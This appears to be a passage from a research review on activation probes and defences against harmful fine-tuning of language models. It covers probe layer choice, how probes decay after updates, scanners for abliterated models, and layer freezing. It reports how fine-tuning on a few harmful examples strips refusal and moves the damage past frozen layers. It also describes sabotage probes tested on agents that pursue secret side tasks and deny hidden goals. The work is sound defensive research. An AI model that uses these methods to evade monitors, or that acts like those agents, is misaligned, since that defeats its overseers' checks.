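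Next, the researcher would fine-tune all the copies on the same new data, with every layer free to change, and count the updates until the behaviour becomes half as common. Some runs would use data that contradict the behaviour, and others would use unrelated data. Repeating the experiment with several behaviours and random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

Half of the runs should use Billa's equalized updates, and the rest ordinary updates. If the late copies lose the behaviour first only under ordinary updates, the likely cause is that those updates change late layers more. If they also lose it first under equalized updates, late placement itself makes a behaviour easier to remove. If the order in which the copies lose the behaviour varies with the behaviour or the new data, a developer can't use depth to predict what a fine-tune will remove.

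## Where to read a behaviour: choosing layers for probes and keeping them accurate

Because the residual stream carries information from each layer to later ones, an operator can usually choose among many layers for a probe. Long prompts and model updates tend to reduce a probe's accuracy more than a slightly wrong choice of layer does.

### How much the layer matters

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, compared layers in four models by training small classifiers on the activations to recognize 14 kinds of harm labelled in BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each classifier works like a pair of linear probes and flags a text if either probe would.

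They put the difference at about 3 percentage points between layers of the same model and about 8 between models. Their detailed results show larger differences between layers in two of the models:

| Model | Layers tested | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 8 | 81.2% (layer 4) | 89.0% (layer 28) |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct | 9 | 91.0% (layers 4 and 24) | 98.5% (layer 30) |
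| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 9 | 92.8% (layer 12) | 95.6% (layers 4 and 20) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 87.4% (layer 20) | 88.1% (layer 24) |

The 3-point figure holds only for the base model. In Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, the classifiers got 1.5% of texts wrong at the best layer and 9% at the worst, so testing several layers first is worth the small effort.

Accuracy rose fairly steadily with depth in Qwen2-1.5B, but the pattern was much less regular in Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, where layer 8 reached 95.2% and layer 24 only 91.0%. The base model showed no trend. Uehara and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves safety information towards the output, but they saw a clear trend in only one instruction-tuned model.

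A small dataset may not identify a single best layer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?") and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar words with harmful intent. Tsatsos chose the layer eight times for each model, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. Using one fixed layer per model gave much the same results.

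### Reading several layers

An operator can avoid choosing a single layer by reading several. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) used activations from six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, to detect sabotage by AI agents. Their simplest design trains a linear probe at each layer and averages the scores of the probes that fit the training data well enough. Their most complex design is a small transformer that combines activations across both tokens and layers.

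The researchers trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on agents in two simulated work environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where some agents had a secret side task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

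The strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena. The best text monitors given the agents' actions but not their reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The probes also used a large training set and the added question, so this comparison doesn't show how much better six layers are than one.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) compared a single-layer probe with an ensemble over four layers, both adapted from probes for other models. The attacker could try 20 endings for a prompt to lower the probe's score. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the single-layer probe caught 50% of the attacks and the ensemble caught 64%. A probe trained on the monitored model itself caught 83%, so training on that model helped more than adding layers.

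### What a production probe has to handle

The Gemini probes described earlier read a single middle layer. Kramár and colleagues put most of their effort into the kinds of text a probe would encounter in use, and tested it on traffic that differed from its training data. The table compares a linear probe, the design they selected and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
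|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
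| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose 20 consecutive harmful tokens in a 900,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is about −0.9999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest, which would be 5 in this example.

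Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because a long prompt has many chances to trigger a false alarm. One design that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The operator then has to set a threshold. Real attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people or systems that review the flags. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% produces about 70 false alarms per attack. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted error, with a weight of 50 on flagging ordinary traffic, 5 on missing an attack and 2 on flagging a harmless security question.

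An operator can combine the probe with a language model by adding a second threshold. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large.

The selected probe still missed two-fifths of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and the researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

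### Choosing the property to probe

A probe that detects whether a model recognises harm can keep working after the model has failed to refuse, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, so it suits an operator who wants to catch harmful requests. Its labels depend only on the prompts, so the operator can reuse them when the model changes.

Such a probe may respond to how harmful a prompt sounds. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that saw only the prompt's text. On prompts from OR-Bench, another test set, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Before using a probe, an operator should compare it with a text classifier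 on data from a different source.

Predicting whether the model will comply requires a probe trained on the model's own decisions. The researcher has to collect harmful requests, record which ones the model refuses, and repeat this whenever the model changes. Checking the response is often easier. A decision probe is mainly useful when the operator needs a warning before the model answers, or suspects that the model's refusals have become unreliable.

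When an agent might lie about its actions, a probe needs to detect whether a statement conflicts with what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one was telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. A monitor that saw only the denials could not have done so, because they were identical.

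### How probes age when the model is updated

Operators often change a model after training a probe on it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how this affects linear probes for Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained four kinds of probe at six layers, from 4 to 24, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan then applied the probes unchanged to updated versions of the models.

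Some updates only quantized the model, meaning that they stored its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA to train it on general instructions, refusals or the removal of personal information. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model. The table summarizes 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample:

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
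|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

How often probes degraded depended heavily on the property being probed. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for XSTest. The personal-information probes may have degraded most often partly because some of the LoRA training changed how the models handled that kind of text. Duan calls the XSTest probe "refusal-compliance", but its labels record whether a prompt is safe, not whether the model refuses it. Its stability is therefore not evidence that a probe for the model's decision to refuse or comply would stay accurate.

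A small fall in AUROC can also come with a larger practical loss. For the harmful-request probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

The loss varied with depth, but no simple choice of layer avoided it. LoRA made probes worse at most of the layers tested, and QLoRA harmed them most around the middle layers. The results don't show late probes losing accuracy fastest, even though Billa found that fine-tuning changes activations most near the output. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the direction it reads, so a large change in other directions may have no effect.

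Duan retrained probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. The activations still contained the information, but the old probes no longer decoded it correctly.

Duan also repaired probes without new labels, by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a matrix that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe can then run on the converted activations. In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half its loss or reached an AUROC of 0.70, but typical results were much better. For personal information, the repaired probes scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

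Damage A in the six-layer example shows why such a repair can work. The harm signal fell from 1 to 0.4, so the probe missed every harmful request at its old threshold, although it still ranked requests correctly. Running the same prompts through both models would show that the new signal is 0.4 times the old one. Multiplying it by 2.5 would then make the old threshold work again.

Because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, a probe that seems unaffected in Duan's results may still need a new threshold, as Lee and colleagues' frozen probe did. An operator who fine-tunes a model should therefore check the rates of missed attacks and false alarms before redeploying it. Duan found that probe and model features known before an update can help predict which probes will degrade most, so operators with many probes could check those first.

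### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Tsatsos tested larger changes to the model by training a probe on each of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and applying it unchanged to two successors. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its R1 reasoning model.

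The probes ranked prompts almost as well as before, and sometimes better. On XSTest, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for the distilled models and −0.006 to +0.027 for the chat models. On OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had nevertheless rotated by 30° to 35° in the distilled models and 17° to 34° in the chat models. A simple calculation shows why this need not matter much. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, then:

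AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the distance between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the activations also vary equally in every direction, a rotation of θ multiplies d by cos θ. With d = 2, AUROC is 0.92. A 30° rotation lowers d to 1.73 and AUROC to 0.89.

In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes don't read. Directions unrelated to safety had rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

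The scores did rise relative to the threshold. On the distilled models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts at their default threshold, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. The higher scores caused false alarms, whereas in damage A the scores fell and the monitor missed attacks.

These two studies don't show that distillation disrupts probes less than LoRA does. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which also produced the most stable probes in Duan's experiments. Tsatsos also averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Duan used only the final one.

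### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

A base model and its successors have the same number of layers and the same width, so a probe for one can at least be applied to the others. Models from different developers often differ in both. To transfer probes between six models from four families, Alpman and Altun ran 600 unlabelled sentences through each model. For each pair, they found the rotation that best matched one model's activations to the other's, then applied it to the probe's direction. They always read the layer at relative depth 0.6 and didn't search for the best layer in the new model.

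When the label depended only on the prompt, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC. On XSTest, for example, a probe based on the average activation difference between safe and unsafe prompts had an AUROC of 0.97 after transfer and 0.98 when computed in the new model. Chance is 0.5, so the transferred probe kept 0.47 of the 0.48 above chance, or about 98%.

Transfer worked less well for sycophancy, where the label was whether the monitored model changed its answer to agree with the user. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 with one kind of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 with another, partly because the models were often sycophantic on different prompts. A probe that correctly predicts one model's behaviour can be wrong about another's, even if the rotation is perfect.

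Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid choosing a layer altogether. They join the activations from every layer into one long vector g(x) for each text x, and compare it with the vectors for a fixed set of 300 or 600 anchor texts:

r_k(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(a_k) / (|g(x)| |g(a_k)|) )

The result r_k(x) is the angle between the text and anchor k. Every model produces the same number of angles, so a probe trained on one model's angles can read another's.

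The transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC when averaged within each type of task. Probes at a single depth, chosen using the original model, did not consistently do better. But some transfers failed completely. Transferred probes scored about 0.52 when predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a maths problem, while probes trained on that model reached 0.785, so the model contained the information in a form the transferred probes couldn't use.

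Bakker and Louizos also report that their probes, which read every layer and so avoid the need to choose one, lose less accuracy than standard probes after LoRA and QLoRA updates. But Alpman and Altun found that rotating a single-layer probe worked better than this all-layer method on their own four tasks, by 0.11 to 0.19 AUROC depending on the kind of probe.

Both methods are mainly useful when the operator has no labelled data. On XSTest, a transferred probe was about as good as one trained on four labelled examples from the new model. At predicting the difficulty of maths problems, it matched a probe trained on 57 examples. An operator who still has the original training data can usually do better by retraining the probe.

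### Recognizing an altered model

Researchers also use activations to check whether someone has removed a model's safety training. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner from Google Cloud that runs 16 pairs of similar prompts through a model, such as a request to build an explosive at home and a request to build a birdhouse. It then calculates:

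separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation

The score is a prompt's position along the line between the two groups' average activations. The scanner uses whichever layer between 40% and 80% of the model's depth separates the groups most. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 counts as critical.

Messenger tested 14 models and compared the separation with how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests, judged by whether the response began with a refusal phrase. Some of the models had gone through abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from the weights. The table shows seven of them:

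| Model | Separation | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.69 | 75% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4, an uncensored Llama-3.1-8B | 1.38 | 82% |
| DarkIdol 1.2, an uncensored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.45 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |

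The scanner put 10 of the 14 models in the correct category when each was judged by thresholds set on the other 13. One apparent error was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which is officially a chat model but had a separation of 1.39 and complied with 95% of the harmful requests. The measurements were imprecise because 16 pairs is a small sample, and in 62% of them the 95% confidence interval included the passing threshold.

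A model with low separation may still be able to recognize harm. Tsatsos measured an AUROC of 0.908 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which corresponds to a separation of about 1.9 by the formula above. The scanner would rate that as critical. Tsatsos used different prompts and a trained probe, so the two measurements aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the scanner detects weak separation rather than a complete absence of the concept.

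The abliterated Gemma model passed the first check even though it complied with every request. The scanner has a second check for such cases, which compares the model with a trusted original. The model fails if the cosine similarity between their harm directions is 0.8 or less, or if the separation has changed by 20% or more. Messenger says this check catches the Gemma model. But at the layer with the clearest separation, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the model would pass there. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 at other layers, so the choice of layer can determine whether the scanner detects this kind of alteration.

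No choice of layer revealed the change in DarkIdol. The model's separation stayed between 4.01 and 5.45 at every layer from 20% to 90% of depth, and Messenger reports that the model's harm direction was also preserved. This resembles damage B and damage C, where the harm signal is intact but the model no longer turns it into a refusal. The change may be close to the output, but DarkIdol's training procedure isn't public and Messenger did not verify the mechanism.

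Messenger's conclusion that probing activations can't detect this kind of change goes further than the experiment supports. All the scanner's prompt pairs test whether the model distinguishes unacceptable requests from acceptable ones. A probe for the decision to refuse, or one that reads activations during the response, might still detect the change. Sending the model harmful requests is also an easy way to detect it. The 20 requests took two to three minutes per model and immediately revealed it in DarkIdol, although someone could train a model to refuse well-known test questions and answer others. Developers can also train models to evade probes.

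Activations may even carry traces of earlier harmful training in models that refuse equally well. Yang, Yan and colleagues (*DANGERLENS*, 2026) took pairs of Qwen1.5 models, trained one of each pair on 1,000 harmful examples, then gave both the same safety training. They converted each layer's activations during the models' responses into the 20 most likely words, then counted those that named harmful goals or methods.

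The models with harmful training produced slightly more of these words on average. The difference was close to zero at the first layer and clearest in the middle and later layers. In the 4-billion-weight model, it peaked near the middle of the network, at about 0.26 words out of 20. The models with harmful training also became harmful faster in the early stages of a later harmful fine-tune. But the researchers could measure the small difference in word counts only because they had a matching model without the harmful training, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar download would not normally have.

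## Protecting the layers where refusal was found

A company that sells fine-tuning can apply the third inference by finding the layers responsible for refusal, freezing them and letting the customer train the rest.

### Safety layers

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* treats the earlier method from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) as the most direct defence of this kind. The 2025 paper reports that a small set of consecutive layers in the middle of chat models, which it calls safety layers, is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones.

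Researchers search for these layers in two stages. They first examine how the vectors entering each layer vary, to confirm that the layers exist. They then find where the band begins and ends by scaling weights up or down and measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Such requests are useful because the model is close to answering them. In the six-layer example, the model refuses if r is above 1. Suppose a question about how to "kill time" gives r = 1.05. Scaling r by 0.9 lowers it to 0.945, and the model answers. For a plainly harmful request with r = 2, the same scaling lowers r only to 1.8, so the model still refuses and the test doesn't detect the change.

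The published bands are layers 6–12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6–11 of 18 in Gemma-2B and 11–15 of 32 in Phi-3-mini. In the two Llama models, much of the band falls in the first third of the network.

The defence, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes the band and trains all the other layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that it preserved safety significantly better than full fine-tuning, maintained performance and needed less computation. According to Lee and colleagues, those tests trained on either ordinary instructions or examples that plant a backdoor. The result is useful because training on ordinary instructions can destroy refusal, but it gives little evidence of how SPPFT would perform against an attacker who trains on harmful answers and knows which layers are frozen.

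### Filtering the data and repairing the model

A provider can also use a layer finding without freezing anything. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, use one layer's activations to find training examples that look harmless but weaken refusal. Their method, LARF, chooses the layer by a similar scaling test:

sensitivity = (refusals with the layer strengthened − refusals with it weakened) / α

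α is the size of the change, 10% or 20%, and the refusals are again of harmless requests. The most sensitive layer was layer 13 in the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama 3, layer 13 lies just outside the published safety band, but the search began at layer 11, so it excluded most of that band.

LARF then runs each training example through the original model and compares its activation h at that layer with two averages. One comes from harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other from the same requests with refusals:

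score = cos(h, compliant average) − cos(h, refusing average)

A high score means an example is risky. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, its attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 3.5% to 39%. The rate was 18.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples and 0% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The damage also depended on the layer used to select examples. They tried every layer from 11 to 31 in Llama 3, and selecting with layer 13 gave the most damaging set.

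Filtering helped less on data for real tasks. After training on coding data, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 10.25% with LARF's filter and 14.5% with a random one. On maths data, both rates were 14.5%. Two competing filters that don't select a layer did about as well as LARF on the coding data, at 11.0% and 10.75%, so LARF's main advantage there may be speed, as it scored all of Alpaca in half an hour.

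LARF scores examples using a layer's activations in the original model, before the customer has changed any weights, so the customer can't evade it by moving the damage to other layers. An attacker could still look for harmful examples with low scores.

*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the model after fine-tuning. It uses the same sensitivity score but keeps the sign, because strengthening a layer can make the model refuse more or less, depending on the layer. It then trains a LoRA adapter on only the two layers with the highest and lowest scores, using 100 harmful prompts with safe responses.

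SLDR compares each incoming prompt with harmful and harmless reference prompts, using activations from the highest-scoring layer. Prompts closer to the harmful ones go to the repaired model, and the rest go to the customer's model without the adapter.

The test simulated a customer fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with up to 20% harmful examples mixed into the training data. On average, SLDR cut the share of unsafe outputs from 11.54% to 0.08%, with accuracy on the reviews at 92.32%, compared with 92.39% without it. The method with the next-lowest unsafe rate, 1.50%, lowered accuracy to 84.86%. The attack did only moderate damage to Llama. It did more to a Mistral model, where SLDR reduced unsafe outputs from 49.4% to 0.1%.

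Much of the preserved accuracy comes from the routing, because film reviews are easy to distinguish from harmful requests. Accuracy would be harder to preserve for a security firm whose everyday questions sound alarming. The quick recovery is also weak evidence that the two chosen layers are special, since Guo and colleagues restored refusal after a harmless fine-tune with as few as ten safety examples, without targeting specific layers.

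### Freezing up to the transition

Lee and colleagues tested the freezing defence against an attacker who knows about it. They fine-tuned six chat models on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds for each number, and counted a refusal only if it was fluent.

Probes trained before the attack still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones afterward, but their original thresholds mostly stopped working. A provider can recover some of the lost accuracy by choosing a new threshold using only harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) from 0.60 to 0.71 on unseen prompts.

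Patching in the original model's state brought refusal back at a repeatable depth. After an attack with 100 examples, the average transition ranged from a relative depth of 0.47 in Tülu-3-8B to 0.81 in Yi-1.5-9B. In every model, it was the same after 50 examples as after 100. The transition came earlier after smaller attacks, as in Llama-3.1-8B, where it was at 0.38 after five examples and 0.53 after 100.

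If the original model's state at the transition is enough for refusal, even with the attacker's later layers still running, then keeping every layer up to that point unchanged might preserve refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this by freezing those layers and repeating the attack with 100 harmful examples. Before the attack, all six models refused at least 91% of harmful requests. The table counts layers from 0, so the transition at layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B is in the sixteenth of its 32 layers.

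| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal after the attack, with freeze | Unsafe answers, no freeze | Unsafe answers, with freeze | Transition, no freeze | Transition, with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 19 | 22–23 |
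| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 36–40 | 43 |

Freezing these layers did not preserve refusal in any of the six models, even in Yi, where they made up five-sixths of the network. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B with the same layers frozen gave the same result as LoRA.

Freezing the published safety bands worked no better against this attack. The four models those bands came from refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, and freezing an equally wide band elsewhere worked about as well. The original tests of SPPFT used different training data, so these results don't contradict them. But success against fine-tuning on ordinary instructions is a poor guide to what happens after fine-tuning on harmful ones.

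Freezing looks more effective when measured by unsafe answers. Llama-Guard rated fewer answers unsafe with the freeze in all six models, while freezing the same number of layers at the output end had little or no such effect in most of them. The share of answers that did not refuse but were still rated safe rose from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. For instance, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, Llama restated the request and called it illegal. The freeze therefore preserved some caution after explicit refusal had gone, but around half or more of the answers were still unsafe in five of the six models.

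### Where the damage moved

With the first layers frozen, the transition had to move beyond them, because the attacked model is identical to the original up to the frozen boundary and patching there changes nothing. The transition's distance from the boundary is therefore the useful measurement. It was about ten layers in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and nine in the other five models.

Lee and colleagues also froze progressively more layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Freezing layers 0–5 left the transition at layer 15. Freezing layers 0–11 left it at 15 in one of three seeds and moved it to 18 in the other two. Once the frozen region covered the original transition, the damage moved much closer to the output. It appeared at layers 27–28 with layers 0–17 frozen, 29–30 with layers 0–23 frozen, and 30 or later with layers 0–27 frozen.

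Patching in the opposite direction supports the same account. The original Llama stopped refusing completely when the researchers replaced its layer 28 state with the one from the model attacked with layers 0–17 frozen. When the replacement state came from a harmlessly fine-tuned model, the refusal rate was 78–85%. The changes in the attacked model's late layers were therefore enough to end refusal.

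The unrestricted attack had also changed those late layers, but too weakly to end refusal once the original state was patched in at layer 15. Freezing the earlier layers made training change the remaining ones more. As the frozen region grew, the average change in each matrix that could still be trained rose to 157% of the unrestricted attack's, while the total weight change fell to 55%.

The six-layer example shows how this can happen. In it, layer 1 writes the harm signal h = 1 and layer 3 writes the refusal signal r = 2h. Suppose an attack causes damage B, which cuts the factor in layer 3 to 0.4. Patching locates the transition at layer 3, so the defender freezes layers 1 to 3.

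The next attack can't cause damage B, but it can still cause damage C, in which layer 4 subtracts 1.5h and leaves r = 0.5. This moves the transition to layer 4. The defender had no reason to freeze layer 4, because it had no part in refusal before the attack. If the defender freezes layer 4 too, layer 5 can learn the same subtraction. Freezing only layer 1 would change nothing, because damage B would still be possible and the transition would stay at layer 3. Something similar happened in Llama when the frozen region stopped at layer 5.

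The example also shows why freezing works against small attacks. Suppose a few harmful examples can change each layer's number by at most 0.3. With every layer free, the attack lowers h to 0.7 and the factor in layer 3 to 1.7, which makes r = 1.19. If layers 4, 5 and 6 then each subtract 0.3h, or 0.21, r ends at 0.56 and the model answers. With layers 1 to 3 frozen, r starts at 2 and the last three layers can subtract only 0.9 in total, so r stays at or above 1.1 and the model still refuses. If more examples allow a change of 0.5 per layer, those three layers can subtract 1.5, which lowers r to 0.5, and the model answers.

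A defender therefore can't use the transition depth of one attack to predict where the next one will do its damage. Similarly, in experiments by Hase and colleagues, tracing a fact didn't identify the best layer to edit. The transition also didn't consistently match the point where the original model finishes writing its refusal signal. That point came later than the transition in two of the four models Lee and colleagues checked, and earlier in the other two.

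### When freezing works

Freezing can preserve nearly all refusals when attacks use fewer harmful examples. The table shows refusal rates after these smaller attacks. The number of examples differs between models because some are harder to break. OLMo-2-13B is missing because no unrestricted attack on it with five or ten examples succeeded in this comparison.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Frozen up to the transition | Same number frozen at the output end |
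|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The defence held at ten examples in Llama but had collapsed by 25. Which layers were frozen clearly mattered in Llama, OLMo-2-7B and Tülu. In Yi, freezing either set of layers preserved most refusals, so the benefit there may come simply from leaving the attack fewer weights to change.

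A provider is more likely to encounter harmful examples mixed into a customer's ordinary data. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, 5% of them harmful. Refusal stayed at 74–92% when the layers were frozen and fell to 0–10% when they were not, and the frozen model still learned most of the task. With the layers frozen, refusal was only 8–14% when 15% of the data was harmful, and at most 4% when 35% was.

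These runs all used 100 examples, so they don't show whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters. At 5%, only five examples were harmful, and the freeze also withstood five harmful examples when Llama trained on nothing else. If 5% of a customer's 10,000 examples were harmful, that would be 500, five times as many as in the largest attack tested. A provider can't assume that 5% is safe in a dataset of that size.

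The OLMo models were also much harder to attack through their last layers. When Lee and colleagues let the attack change only the last two layers, OLMo-2-7B kept 33–50% of its refusals and OLMo-2-13B kept 71–78%. When the attack could change only the last layer, they kept 66–73% and 90–96%, and none of OLMo-2-13B's answers were unsafe. In the other four models, refusal was at most 13% in either case.

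This defence works for the two OLMo models, but the customer's task would also have to fit into one or two layers. The opposite arrangement, in which the attack could change only the first four layers, was much weaker. Refusal fell to between 0% and 32% across the six models, and between 50% and 95% of answers were unsafe. This is a problem for any defence that freezes only a band in the middle, because the early layers can still be changed.

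### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair attacked models by removing part of the change the attack made to their weights. The change to each weight matrix is itself a matrix, which can be written as a sum of simple components ordered by size. Removing the two largest components of each change restored refusal to 76–100% in four models. Removing two random components never brought it above 26%.

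On Llama-3.1-8B, longer ordinary training on the harmful data weakened the repair. The repaired model refused 85% of harmful requests on average after one pass through the data and 34% after eight. After an attack designed with the repair in mind, it refused 0%.

From these failures, the paper draws five checks for anyone who wants to base a defence on a localization result:

1. **Tell the attacker about the defence.** Both freezing and the two-component repair looked promising until the attack took them into account, and then refusal fell to zero.
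2. **Report the range in which it works.** On Llama, the freeze holds at five harmful examples and fails at 100. Either result alone would be misleading.
3. **Test harmless requests too.** Adding the refusal direction back into an attacked Qwen model raised refusal of harmful requests to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
4. **Compare it with a matched control.** One published type of repair projects the weight change onto directions associated with safety training. Against two attacks adapted to the two-component repair, it restored refusal to 92–98%, but so did shrinking the weight change by the same amount.
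5. **Give the defender a way to see failure.** A detector set to raise false alarms on about 5% of harmless fine-tunes caught only 3 of 14 cases in which the two-component repair had failed.

The first check is the hardest for SLDR to pass, because an attacker who knows the routing rule could try to phrase harmful requests so that they never reach the repaired model. Zhang and colleagues do report a wide range for the second check, with unsafe outputs near zero even when 90% of the training data was harmful.

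The five checks come from a fairly narrow set of attacks. Lee and colleagues used one source of harmful examples and one training objective, never used more than 100 harmful examples, and moved the frozen boundary step by step in only one model. Testing more kinds of attack could reveal further weaknesses, but it couldn't show that a freeze is secure if it already fails against this one.

### Hosted fine-tuning

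A provider can enforce a freeze, and should consider one when the main worry is that a customer has accidentally included a few harmful examples. The provider has to test its own model to decide where to set the boundary, since the same approach preserved nearly all refusals in OLMo-2-7B and at most about half in Tülu with 25 examples. Filtering the data first could help keep the number of harmful examples low enough for the freeze to work, though a provider would need to test the combination.

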